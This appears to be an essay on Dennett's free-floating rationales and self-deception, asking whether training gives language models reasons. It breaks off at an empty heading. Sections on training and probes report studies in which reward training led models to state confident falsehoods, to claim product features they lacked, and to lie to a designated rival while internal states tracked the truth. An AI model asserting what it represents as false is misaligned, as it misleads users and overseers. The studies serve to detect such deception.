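# Free-floating rationales: whether natural selection and gradient descent have reasons, and whether such reasons can count as an intent to self-deceive

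## Self-deception, intention and training: what the question is

A free-floating rationale is a reason for a trait or behaviour that no individual, designer or process represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term for the reasons he saw in the products of natural selection. Self-deception is, roughly, forming or keeping a false belief, against one's evidence, because of one's own motive. Philosophers disagree about whether a self-deceiver must intend to cause the false belief. The two topics meet when a system behaves somewhat like a self-deceiver and its history of selection or training explains why, but nobody can find an intention in it. Large language models, the neural networks that run chat assistants, are possible examples, because training can leave a model stating one thing while its internal states encode another.

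### Two cases

Allison's daughter is struggling at school. Her reading scores have dropped for two years, her teacher has written home twice, and homework that should take twenty minutes takes the whole evening. Allison has seen all of this but believes her daughter is doing fine. She thinks the tests fell on bad days and the teacher is impatient with lively children. If the same letters had been about a neighbour's child, Allison would have read them correctly. The case is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), in which a mother believes, against most of the evidence available to her, that her daughter has no learning difficulties. The letters and the homework are additions.

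In the machine case, a user asks a chat model when a little-known composer died. The model answers without qualification that she died in 1847, but while it produces that sentence, its internal states mark the claim as probably false. During training, people had compared pairs of answers and tended to prefer the confident one, and the training procedure had shifted the network towards the kind of answer they preferred. The result is a mismatch between what the model asserts and what its internal representations mark as true or likely.

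Allison and the chat model each state a claim despite having information against it, and part of the explanation has nothing to do with evidence. Allison believes what she says, but it is disputed whether a chat model believes anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes it as highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, goals or intentions, or can make assertions. So when applied to a model here, "asserts" means only that it outputs a declarative sentence. If the chat model has something like a belief about the composer, its internal states suggest that the belief is against 1847, which makes the case look closer to lying than to self-deception.

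### The traditional model and its paradoxes

The likeness to lying does not by itself rule the case out, since the traditional model of self-deception starts from one person deceiving another. In ordinary deception, A intentionally gets B to believe some proposition p while knowing, or truly believing, that p is false. If one person fills both roles, that person must hold contradictory beliefs, p as the victim and not-p as the deceiver, and must intend to produce the belief in p. On this model, Allison believes at some level that her daughter is struggling and intends to make herself believe otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two attractions of the model. It separates self-deception from plain error, because a mistake is an accident and Allison's belief is not, and it helps explain why people hold self-deceivers responsible.

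Each condition raises a paradox. The contradictory beliefs raise the static paradox, which concerns the self-deceiver's state of mind at a given moment. It seems impossible to believe, in full awareness, both that one's daughter is struggling and that she is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* sets out Donald Davidson's partial answer. A person can believe p and also believe not-p without believing the single proposition "p and not-p", as long as something in the mind keeps the two beliefs apart.

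The intention to deceive oneself raises the dynamic paradox, which concerns how a person becomes self-deceived. Suppose Allison puts the teacher's letters in a drawer so that she will come to believe that nothing is wrong. If she is aware of this plan, she knows why the letters need hiding, and the plan should fail. If she is unaware of it, it is unclear in what sense the plan is hers. A few philosophers have concluded that self-deception, strictly understood, cannot happen. Most have tried to change the model of self-deception rather than deny that it happens.

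An account of self-deception can drop either the intention or the contradictory beliefs and keep the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, José Luis Bermúdez and William Talbott keep the intention and drop the contradictory beliefs. For the chat model, the intention is the harder condition to meet. A researcher can look for something like a contradiction between the model's internal state and a sentence it produces, but it is much less clear where to look for an intention.

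### Intentionalist and deflationary accounts

Intentionalist accounts hold that in the central cases the self-deceiver intends to bring about the false or unwarranted belief, a requirement called the intent clause. An intention here is a state of a subject that represents a goal and guides what the subject does towards it. So for an intentionalist, Allison has a state that represents believing in her daughter's progress as a goal and guides her hand to the drawer. Intentionalists disagree about the goal. She might intend to believe something she takes to be false, or she might only intend to believe that her daughter is doing well, for reasons unconnected with the evidence. Most intentionalists answer the dynamic paradox by separating the deceiver from the deceived, either in time or by dividing the mind.

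On deflationary accounts, a motivated bias is enough for self-deception. In the basic form of the best-known account, Alfred Mele's, a person enters self-deception if the belief she acquires is false, her motives bias how she treats the relevant data, this biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and the data she has better support the opposite belief. (Mele later added two conditions, one of which is that she consciously thinks there is a significant chance that the belief is false.) Allison meets the basic conditions without planning to deceive herself. She wants her daughter to be well, and this wish leads her to blame a bad report on a bad day. She may even do things on purpose, such as looking for flaws in the reading test, provided that she thinks she is finding out the truth. Some deflationists add that her belief has the function of calming her fear, and that this function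 explains the bias that intentionalists would explain by an intention.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text and, by means of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Gradient descent is the procedure that sets the weights. It starts from a measure of error. For each weight, the procedure computes how the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and it then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Training consists of a great many such steps. If θ stands for the weights, L for the error and η for the size of the step, one step is

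θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, is the list of those computed effects. To raise a reward, the procedure adds the step where it would otherwise subtract it.

The result of training depends on the choice of L. In the first phase, L penalizes the network for predicting text badly. The network receives a passage up to some point, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Whether the passage is true does not affect the penalty. Reference books rarely hedge the dates of composers, so a network that predicts their prose well will already tend to state such dates without hedging before anyone has rewarded it for confidence.

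Learning from rewards works on answers that the model has itself produced. There is no correct next token to compare them with. Something scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network does the scoring. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes three stages: developers fine-tune the model on good examples, train a reward model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward that this second network predicts. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual error for training the reward model as the average over many pairs of

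−log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))

Here x is the prompt, y_c the answer the rater chose, y_r the one the rater rejected, R the reward model's score, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The error is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one.

If raters like confident answers, R will tend to learn that preference. Leng and colleagues tested this by attaching either a high confidence score (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3) to the same answer. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the high-confidence version, whether raters had originally chosen the answer or rejected it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the best then available, on answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure". All five gave significantly higher rewards to direct wrong answers than to hedged wrong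 ones, and their accuracy in picking out correct answers fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried the hedge.

Those experiments concern the scorer, whereas *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the models that such training produces. The researchers had AI assistants advise shoppers and controlled what each assistant was told about a product. Before RLHF, a Llama-3-8b model claimed that the product had the feature the shopper wanted in 20.9% of cases when its information did not settle the matter, and in 11.8% when its information ruled the feature out. After RLHF aimed at the shopper's immediate satisfaction, the figures were 84.5% and 67.9%. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions about the feature did not worsen to the same degree, and Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused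 about it. However, they measured what the model "believed" by the probability it gave to its first token on those questions, which is also an output. Fully supporting the composer case would require examining the model's internal workings.

### Reading a network's internal states

As a network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier fitted to these numbers. In the simplest version, a researcher runs many statements known to be true or false through the network, records the activations h, and searches for a direction w such that w·h is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. If w also separates true statements from false ones that weren't used to fit it, the activations carry information about truth, or about something correlated with it.

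Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used probes to study almost exactly the gap in the composer case. They had models answer each question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual share at 0.80. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state, and its direction was nearly at right angles to the first (a cosine below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction). The network contained a fair estimate of its own reliability, but its stated confidence mostly depended on something else. This model had only learned to predict text, so a gap between internal estimate and stated confidence can exist before any rater has rewarded confidence, even if rewards then widen it.

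Some mismatches between a model's internal states and its answers have even more mundane causes. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model to check 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid. It answered YES every time, yet probes on its activations identified the correct verdict with a score of 0.96 out of 1. Even the model's final output scores were mostly higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. It never answered NO because the cut-off between YES and NO was so low that every conclusion scored above it.

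*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a closer match to the composer. Reward training taught a model to report a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival, and the model gave the rival a false answer on every trial tested. A probe fitted only on conversations with the ally got the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The model's answer to the ally matches the truth, so a probe fitted only on those conversations can track the upcoming answer and still appear to detect the truth. However, the prompt stated the bit, so the successful probe may have been reading a stored copy of it.

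None of this establishes that the network uses what the probe detects. An internal representation here means a pattern that carries information and that the model uses as a source of that information. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) shows how a pattern can carry information that the model doesn't use. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones in the language model Minerva-7B with an accuracy of 0.77, but removing the direction it had found changed only three of the model's outputs, no more than removing an unrelated direction did. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the further concern that truth probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. The composer case stipulates that the pattern marks the claim as probably false and that the model uses it that way, which is more than a probe alone can establish.

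### Three things called a reason

To ask why Allison put the letters away, or why the model said 1847, is to ask for a reason, and "reason" can mean at least three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes them using Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Othello has no normative reason to kill her, because she is faithful and so nothing counts in favour of killing her. His motivating reason, the consideration in light of which he acts, is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she is unfaithful.

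Allison's case divides in the same way. Her fear for her daughter explains why she misreads the letters. Her own reason, which she would give if a friend asked, is that the teacher is impatient. It is debatable whether anything counts in favour of her belief, since the evidence does not but the belief spares her some distress. For the chat model, only the explanation is easy to give, which is that raters preferred confident answers. One could say that a higher score counted in favour of answering flatly, but it is hard to say for whom. Nothing described so far is a consideration that the model acted on.

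The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* mention a very broad use of "explanatory reason" that covers anything that features in the explanation of anything, so that a storm is the reason for a power cut. Natural selection and gradient descent obviously supply reasons of this sort, but that isn't enough to show an intention. Even a motivating reason wouldn't be an intention, because the encyclopedia distinguishes motivating reasons from goals and intentions. In its usage, a motivating reason is a consideration in the light of which someone acts, while a goal is what the person acts for.

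There are three questions here, and answering yes to one does not settle the next. The first is whether natural selection has reasons in a stronger sense than the storm does. The second is whether gradient descent supplies reasons of that same kind, given that training, unlike evolution, involves engineers and raters who may have represented some of the reasons themselves. The third is whether such a reason could be the intention missing from the chat model's case. The difficulty with the third is that an intention represents a goal, while a free-floating rationale is by definition a reason that nothing represents. If such a reason could count as an intention, though, it would avoid the dynamic paradox, because nobody can catch themselves acting on a reason that nobody represents.

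## Dennett's case that natural selection has reasons nobody represents

Dennett thinks the products of natural selection are for something, unlike a power cut caused by a storm. He introduced free-floating rationales in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), a paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* about how scientists should describe animals that seem to have minds. Strict behaviourists avoided all talk of what an animal thinks or wants, and Dennett considered it too early to commit to detailed models of how animals process information. In the meantime, he recommended the intentional stance, a method he had already worked out for machines.

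### The intentional stance

To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. An engineer could in principle predict its next move from the state of its circuits, and a programmer could work through its program, but an opponent does better to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will pick a good move. According to the abstract of Dennett's 1988 summary of the theory, reproduced in PsychTable's *Intentional Stance*, anything that people can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, whatever is inside it.

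Dennett uses "intentional" in a technical sense. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define intentionality as aboutness, which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks. Hopes and fears have it too, and an intention to do something is only one case. So a chess computer can be an intentional system in Dennett's sense before anyone has shown that it has the kind of intention the intent clause requires.

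### The broken-wing display

Many ground-nesting birds feign a broken wing when a predator approaches. The predator goes after what looks like an easy meal, and the bird draws it away from the nest. The trick seems to work. *The Scientist* reports that Kentish plovers' nests survived longer when the birds made more use of a risky version, performed on the spot close to the predator.

A bird that deceived predators as a con artist deceives people would need beliefs about what the predator wants and what it would come to believe. Dennett illustrates this with an imagined soliloquy, a device he took from the biologist Richard Dawkins. The bird reasons that it can't protect its chicks from a predator that finds them, and that this predator soon will find them unless something distracts it. It also reasons that the predator would like to eat it but will give chase only if it thinks it has a reasonable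 chance, and that the sight of a bird that can't fly would make it think so. Dennett thought it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. In his more realistic soliloquy, the bird sees a predator and feels a tremendous urge to do a silly dance.

This was a judgement about birds rather than an experimental result, and the birds may understand more than an urge requires but less than the soliloquy does. Researchers have walked towards plovers' nests to see how the birds respond, and one suggestion from that work is that some birds want to lead the intruder away and adjust their behaviour to do so. Dennett's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because he asks what we should say if the least flattering interpretation were true and the display were only a tropism, an automatic response to a stimulus.

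*In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (Benzon, 2015) quotes Dennett's answer at length. He says we would stop crediting the individual bird with the reason for the deception, but the reason would still exist. The display evolved because it deceives predators, and explaining why birds perform it on just these occasions requires picking out that effect from countless other facts about their ancestors. On who recognized the advantage, Dennett writes, "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody." When an animal turns out to be too simple to have had the reason, but its clever behaviour is still no coincidence, we attribute the rationale to the evolving genotype instead of the individual.

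A coincidental benefit does not give a trait a rationale. If a plover whose wing really is broken happens to draw a fox away from its nest, the chicks benefit, but that benefit does not explain why the wing is broken. The broken-wing display has a rationale because earlier displays saved chicks, and those chicks inherited the tendency to perform it.

People already reason this way about bodies. Some moths and butterflies have wing spots that look like eyes. Most people are happy to say that the spots are there to fool predators, even though nobody supposes that the insects thought of putting them there.

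### Why Dennett thinks the rationale is real

Dennett argued in 1983 that "rationale" is more than a figure of speech in the story about the plovers. To say the rationale is there, on his account, is to say that it has predictive power within some domain, and therefore explanatory power. For example, if bats are the only predators in a region, we don't expect the moths there to have eyespots, because bats see poorly and a visual trick would be wasted on them.

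The same prediction follows from a purely causal account, on which eyespots spread only where they make predators hesitate. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, accepts that one can describe any process of selection without the language of reasons. He objects that such descriptions are cumbersome and full of unwanted detail, and that they miss a pattern which supports predictions and claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. *Nature's Mind* (2005), a blog post defending Dennett, gives the example of ants, which carry dead nestmates out of the nest because they react to oleic acid given off by the corpses. The post argues that ants would have evolved to react to a different chemical if corpses had given off that one instead. The need to keep the nest clean explains the behaviour in both cases, whereas the chemistry of the actual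 ants explains it in only one. A reader objected in the comments that the ants might just as well have evolved an entirely different strategy.

The reader has a point, and Dennett had conceded something similar years earlier. *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (Dennett 1993) discusses snails with a parasite that castrates them. A critic had claimed that principles of optimal design predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett thought they predict only that the snails either will or won't. If they don't, the parasites may destroy their hosts and themselves, or the two may continue in a semi-stable cycle. He wrote that there are "no guarantees, only the rationales of hindsight". A rationale is therefore a poor guide to what selection will produce next, but a better guide to where a trait will be missing, as with the moths, and to why an existing trait has lasted.

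Biologists explain the traits that did appear through adaptationism, the practice of looking for the advantage that led selection to preserve a trait. Dennett's example is a species that lays four eggs. The adaptationist assumes that there is a good reason for the number, asks what would have to be true for three to be too few and five too many, and does the calculation using energy, food and the chicks' chances of survival. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had complained that one can always make up such a story. Dennett agrees that a plausible story proves nothing, but he points out that it has implications elsewhere. If some of these turn out false, the biologist may go looking for a factor she had overlooked. He also thinks that the practice is hard to avoid, because anyone who says that eyes are for seeing is committed to the view that selection preserved eyes because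 they let animals see.

Dennett (2014), in *The Evolution of Reasons*, compares a rationale that is in nobody's head to a centre of gravity. An asteroid's centre of gravity is a point fixed by how its mass is spread out, not a piece of rock, and it was there before any physicist thought of calculating it. In the same way, Dennett argues, deceiving predators was the reason for the display before any biologist noticed.

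Benzon thinks this treats an idea as an object. He takes the rationale to be a concept in the observer's mind, and thinks only the pattern of interaction between bird, nestlings and predator exists in the world. His view and Dennett's are closer than they sound, since Dennett needs little more than a pattern that doesn't depend on observers. Dennett's comparison with centres of gravity makes a good case that something can be real without anyone representing it. But it leaves a gap, because a reason is supposed to count in favour of something and a centre of gravity doesn't.

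### "How come" and "what for"

Dennett tries to close that gap by describing how reasons could have arisen in a world that had none. He distinguishes two senses of the English word "why": "how come", which is a question about how something came about and doesn't imply that it has a purpose, and "what for", which is a question about its purpose. The storm fully explains how come the power failed, and the power cut had no purpose. We can also explain how someone made a lobster trap, but its narrow entrance has a purpose, which is to let lobsters in and make it hard for them to get out.

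On Dennett's account, evolution starts with "how come" and arrives at "what for". The lifeless Earth had causes but no purposes. It also had cycles, such as the tides, the seasons and thousands of repeating chemical reactions. In passages that Rouse quotes in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Dennett suggests that some chemical cycles came to run inside membranes, which kept out disturbances and so let the cycles continue for longer. Eventually some things persisted or reproduced better than the alternatives around them. From then on, part of the explanation for the shape and order of their parts was what that arrangement did for them. Rouse agrees that living things have goals they can fail to reach, but denies that this is enough for there to be reasons.

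After that, natural selection acts as what Dennett calls an automatic reason finder. Suppose a moth hatches with a dark blotch on each wing, and birds hesitate for an instant before attacking it. The moth leaves slightly more offspring than its neighbours. Among its descendants, those with rounder blotches do slightly better again, and after thousands of generations the wings carry convincing imitations of eyes. The reason for these markings is that they put birds off, but no moth has ever had that thought. The history also looks cleverer than it was. Dennett points out in the 1990 paper that selection may have tried all the stupid moves too, but the failures have disappeared from view.

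Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) traces the idea to Robert MacKenzie, a hostile critic who complained in 1868 that on Darwin's theory one could make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thinks this is exactly right, and that Alan Turing found a counterpart to it. Before Turing, "computers" were people who did calculations and knew what arithmetic was. Turing showed that a machine could do the same calculations without knowing what arithmetic was. Similarly, a newly hatched cuckoo gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and it doesn't need to know why it pushes them.

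The same paper compares a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis fly larva uses to catch food from running water. The two devices are strikingly similar, both in their features and in the reasons for them. Trap makers have understood most of those reasons and explained them to each other, although Dennett allows that trial and error may have produced some of the traps' features. He holds that the reasons for the sieve's features are not represented anywhere, either in the larva's brain or in the process of selection.

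### What Dennett grants and what he withholds

Dennett keeps the quotation marks when he writes that selection "discovers" and "endorses" reasons, and he explains them. Natural selection, he says in the 2014 chapter, "doesn't have a mind, doesn't itself have reasons". So even on his view, it is imprecise to say that natural selection has reasons. There is a reason for the plover's broken-wing display, though the plover need not know it and selection cannot. That reason held before anyone thought of it, and it helps explain why plovers perform the display.

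The display's effect on the chicks' survival explains why the display exists and also counts in its favour, at least by the standard of reproduction. The storm case has no such reason, because a power cut's effects don't explain the power cut. But the display's rationale is less than the reason Othello had when he acted on his belief about Desdemona, because nobody performs the display with its rationale in mind. Nor is the rationale an intention, because neither the plover nor selection is a subject with a state that represents the goal. If Dennett had stopped there, a free-floating rationale could not be the intention that intentionalists look for in a self-deceiver.

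### One sort of explanation

In the abstract of the 1983 paper, Dennett called the intentional stance a "cousin" of adaptationism, but he soon came to think the two were much more closely related.

Dennett (1988) developed the bolder thesis in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, in reply to an argument about computers. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a computer's states are about things only because its programmers' thoughts are, much as the marks on a shopping list mean "milk" only because of the person who wrote them. Human thoughts, on this view, have meaning in their own right. The usual response was to deny that computers get all their meaning from people, but Dennett argued that the meaning of human thoughts is derived too. In the central passages, quoted in Nanay (2006), *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, he argues that natural selection designed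 human beings as survival machines for their genes, and that a shopping list in the head has no more meaning of its own than one on paper. He writes that human intentionality is real but derives from that of natural selection, "which is just as real".

This is hard to square with the later statement that selection has no mind and no reasons of its own. The definition of an intentional system removes part of the conflict, since a thing without a mind qualifies if people can predict and explain it by treating it as rational. But "just as real" implies that selection is on a par with human beings, and nothing in the argument about the plovers shows that. Dennett stood by the thesis in *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett 1994), where he says he is dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed it, because no biologist disputes that bodies are the products of a process that tracks the interests of genes. That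 is true of bodies, but it doesn't follow that human purposes get their content from the same process. Nanay objects that even the claim about bodies requires selection to explain why organisms have the traits they have, which some philosophers of biology deny.

In the 1990 paper, Dennett gives the argument that his thesis most needs. He claims that interpreting a text, a person, a machine and an organism is a single activity applied to different objects. On his view, people are not special, because there need be no fact in the brain about what a person meant. He once umpired a baseball game and, on a close play, jerked his thumb up, the signal for "out", while shouting "safe". When the players asked which he had meant, he didn't know. He decided in favour of the shout because he was more practised at talking than at hand signals, and he notes that anyone else could have reached the same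 verdict. Even if a brain scan had found both intentions, each written in the appropriate place, the players would still have had to interpret what it found.

In another of the paper's thought experiments, Dennett imagines a world where engineers with foresight have been quietly improving organisms for ages alongside natural selection. Biologists there might be unable to tell which designs had had a reason in somebody's mind and which had only a free-floating one. He thinks Martian biologists would have similar trouble if we sent them a laying hen, a Pekingese, a barn swallow and a cheetah and asked which of them breeders had shaped. The Pekingese would look helpless in the wild, but the swallow's fondness for nesting in buildings might make it look like a pet. A design may therefore not reveal whether anyone represented its rationale. There may still be a difference between the two cases,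 and Dennett says that science should still hope to uncover the true history.

By 1993 Dennett was defending the thesis against two critics. Ringen held that biologists can establish what selection preserved a trait for without asking what Mother Nature had in mind. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whose commentary is titled *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, held that one can establish what an animal has in mind without assuming anything about its evolution. Dennett rejected both claims and wrote that there is "just one sort of explanation here", with one set of principles.

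One objection is that engineers look ahead and selection doesn't. Selection only filters, so a useful variation will spread if it arises, but nothing makes it arise because it would be useful. Dennett accepts this and asks how different engineers really are. Some are dull and stuck in their habits. They adopt a good solution if it occurs to them, but it may not. Others are brilliant. He sees no point on this scale at which a system becomes sensitive enough to reasons to count as a real intentional system, with everything below it only resembling one. A perfect intentional system would always respond to what is appropriate because it is appropriate, and he thinks no such system exists, "human or otherwise", any more than a frictionless bearing does.

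Bennett had proposed that we may credit an animal with the concept of food, for instance, if the situations in which it acts have nothing in common except that acting would get it food. Dennett replied that theorists will disagree about whether the animal has a unifying concept or whether the concept is just a convenient label for a list of separate tropisms.

The two ends of a scale can be very different even if it has no sharp boundary, and Dennett often insists that they are. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* quotes his comparison between Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona and a termite mound of similar shape. Gaudí planned his building in advance, but no termite planned the mound. Dennett also says that the brain is more like a termite colony than we might suppose, so Gaudí's foresight must somehow come from parts that have no foresight.

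Other philosophers disagree about how literally to take this. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* classes Dennett with those who treat talk of purpose in nature as useful shorthand for complicated mechanisms. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, takes him to hold that we use the intentional stance to read purposes in both nature and people, which always leaves some room for interpretation. Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, argues that we don't need the intentional stance to explain selection, because Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation. Dennett himself held in 1993 that purpose is neither as illusory as strict Darwinians think nor as irreducible as Bennett thinks.

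### From reasons to intentions

The plover example depends on a clear difference between a bird that understands the trick and a bird that doesn't. Without that difference, there would be no point in attributing the rationale to the genotype instead of the bird. An intentionalist can therefore accept everything Dennett says about plovers and still hold that Allison, who put her daughter's school letters in a drawer, is different because she has a state that represents a goal.

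Dennett's claim that there is only one sort of explanation threatens this reply. If he is right, saying that Allison intended to keep the truth from herself means interpreting her on the assumption that her behaviour makes sense, just as a biologist interprets the plover. Finding a sentence in her brain that stated the goal would not settle whether she had that intention, any more than the scan would have settled what the umpire meant. Dennett's argument makes human intentions look less like definite inner items, and so less different from rationales that nobody represents, but it doesn't show that the plover's rationale is represented.

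Even so, an intention has to belong to someone. *Nature's Mind* distinguishes an animal's own goals from the goals that selection gives its behaviour. The biological function of sex, for example, is reproduction, but people can want sex, and plan carefully to get it, without aiming to reproduce. A couple using contraception are trying to prevent the result that explains their desire. False beliefs could likewise serve a function that is not one of the believer's goals. Dennett later asked, with the psychologist Ryan McKay, whether selection has favoured some false beliefs, but a self-deceiver needs a motive of her own. If a tendency like Allison's spread because it helped her ancestors raise children, that would be a reason why she has it, but it would take a further argument to show that it is also her intention.

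## The case that selection has functions or causes, but no reasons

Dennett's critics agree with him that no mind designed the plover's broken-wing display, but they disagree about how much talk of purposes and reasons is still justified. Ruth Millikan, a philosopher who also bases her theory of mind on natural selection, accepts purposes but treats them as historical facts that need no interpreter. Others accept less, such as Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, who denied that the theory of natural selection can explain even what a trait was selected for.

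### Purposes as facts of history

The design stance is simpler than the intentional stance. Someone who takes it predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do. For example, someone who recognizes a smoke alarm can predict that it will sound when smoke reaches it, without knowing what is inside. Dennett interprets nature's purposes from the intentional stance and treats that stance as the more basic of the two. Millikan argues in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that the design stance is more basic.

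Millikan asks what justifies predictions from the intentional stance. As she reads Dennett, calling an animal rational says only that its behaviour, including behaviour nobody has seen yet, fits a rational pattern. That doesn't explain the behaviour. If every boy in a room was born on a weekday, then Johnny, who is in the room, was born on a weekday, but being in the room isn't why. Nor does seeing part of a pattern give us grounds to expect the rest. If ink marks on the visible corner of a sheet of paper resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm, we shouldn't expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of the city unless we think someone drew a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions are evidence of more to come only if something made the animal sensible. Millikan thinks rational behaviour is far too intricate to be an accident, so natural selection, or something that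 selection produced, must be responsible. Our predictions of what a rational animal will do implicitly rely on that history.

Jonathan Bennett makes a similar argument in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, but gives learning a more independent role. He asks why we should expect an animal that has run, swum and climbed to get food to dig for it when it needs to. Evolution could explain this, since the animal may have inherited many mechanisms that lasted because they got food for its ancestors. Learning could also explain it, even in an animal that had never evolved, an idea Bennett calls biologically lunatic but not confused. Millikan also allows that learning can determine what something is for, but she treats the ability to learn as a product of selection.

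Millikan's larger disagreement with Dennett is over how definite purposes are. The freedom Dennett sees in interpretation comes partly from the way we ascribe beliefs and desires together. When Allison puts the teacher's letter in a drawer, we can say that she fears the letter and wants to forget it, or that she thinks it unimportant and wants a tidy kitchen. Further evidence may count against one interpretation, but we can often save it by changing the other beliefs and desires we ascribe to her. Dennett extends this freedom to nature's purposes. Millikan replies that nobody supposes nature represents its purposes, and that nothing in natural selection resembles a belief or an inference, so an interpreter has no set of beliefs and desires to adjust.

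It can still be unclear what a trait was selected for, but Millikan thinks this unclarity is limited to particular cases. The peacock's tail, for example, is supposed to be an awkward compromise between flying and attracting a mate. It is also unclear whether a frog's visual system signals a fly, food or a particular protein when it triggers a flick of the tongue. Millikan thinks we can rule out "small dark speck", because being a dark speck plays no part in how a successful flick helps to produce more frogs. Choosing between a fly, food and protein is harder, since the choice depends on how abstractly we describe the cause, and she doubts that any principle settles it. But this doesn't make the purpose of the frog's heart vague. She also warns against concluding that a trait's history has gaps just because our evidence about it does.

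Millikan quotes a 1987 passage in which Dennett says that when people seem to be deceiving themselves, interpreting them does not clearly settle what they believe, and there is no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. Millikan accepts that a mind working under bad conditions may contain states with no definite content, but she thinks there is a fact about which states those are. If she is right, there is a fact about whether Allison has a state that represents her own ignorance as a goal, even if the answer is that her state has no clear content.

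Millikan also denies that a predictable effect must be intended. Her example is William, who tries to impress people by belittling their accomplishments and always insults them instead. His friends can predict the insults, but he doesn't intend them, just as people don't intend to flatten the carpets they walk on. By the same reasoning, even if explaining away a bad report reliably comforted Allison, this wouldn't show that she intended to be comforted.

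A purpose in Millikan's sense is more than a regular effect, because a thing can fail to fulfil it. A clothes dryer's circuit diagram shows how the dryer is supposed to work, and it is most useful when the dryer doesn't work that way. If selection gives traits purposes, it gives them a similar standard, which we can use to judge whether a trait is working properly but not whether anyone has a reason to want it to.

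### One goal and no separate reasons

In *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, Rouse describes an organism as a process whose goal is to keep itself and its lineage going, but doubts that this goal divides neatly into a purpose for each trait. The goal doesn't settle how the organism ought to achieve it, and lineages often survive by giving up one way of life for another. To say that plovers have a reason to deceive predators, we must hold the rest of their way of life fixed and ask what would preserve it. Rouse thinks we do this for our own purposes, and that nothing in the birds' lives requires it.

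Rouse supports this with cases in which an animal's behaviour doesn't single out one meaning. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for snakes, leopards and eagles. A call may indicate the predator, but it also correlates with how urgent the danger is, which way to run and whether relatives have noticed. Rouse thinks the monkeys respond to all of this at once. He also recounts a dispute about a prairie dog that dives into its hole when the shadow of a kite passes over. Robert Cummins described this as mistaking the kite for a predator, but John Haugeland replied that we could equally say prairie dogs are easily spooked.

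On Rouse's account, this changes when a species has language and many different practices. People farm, raise families, play games and do science, and the goals of these activities can conflict. Words let people refer to the same thing in different settings and argue about what one activity requires of another. They can then ask whether an action served its goal and whether the goal was worth what they gave up for it. In Rouse's chess example, one reason for moving a threatened piece is to avoid losing it, but the player has a reason to care about that only because keeping the piece helps her win, and winning matters to her. Rouse thinks Dennett fails to distinguish such reasons from the kind that explain why molecules bond.

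This is a real difference between Allison and the plover. We can ask Allison why she dismisses the teacher's letters, and she owes us an answer. Rouse considers the reply, on Dennett's behalf, that once people have learned to give reasons, they can recognize patterns that were already there in other organisms. Rouse grants that evolutionary models find real patterns, but says that a pattern found by isolating one trait is not the organism's own purposiveness. That is a fair warning about models, but it doesn't show that traits have no purposes of their own, because even a vague purpose can exclude most candidates. For example, we may not be able to say exactly what a vervet's alarm call is for, but we can rule out attracting leopards.

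### Selection without a selector

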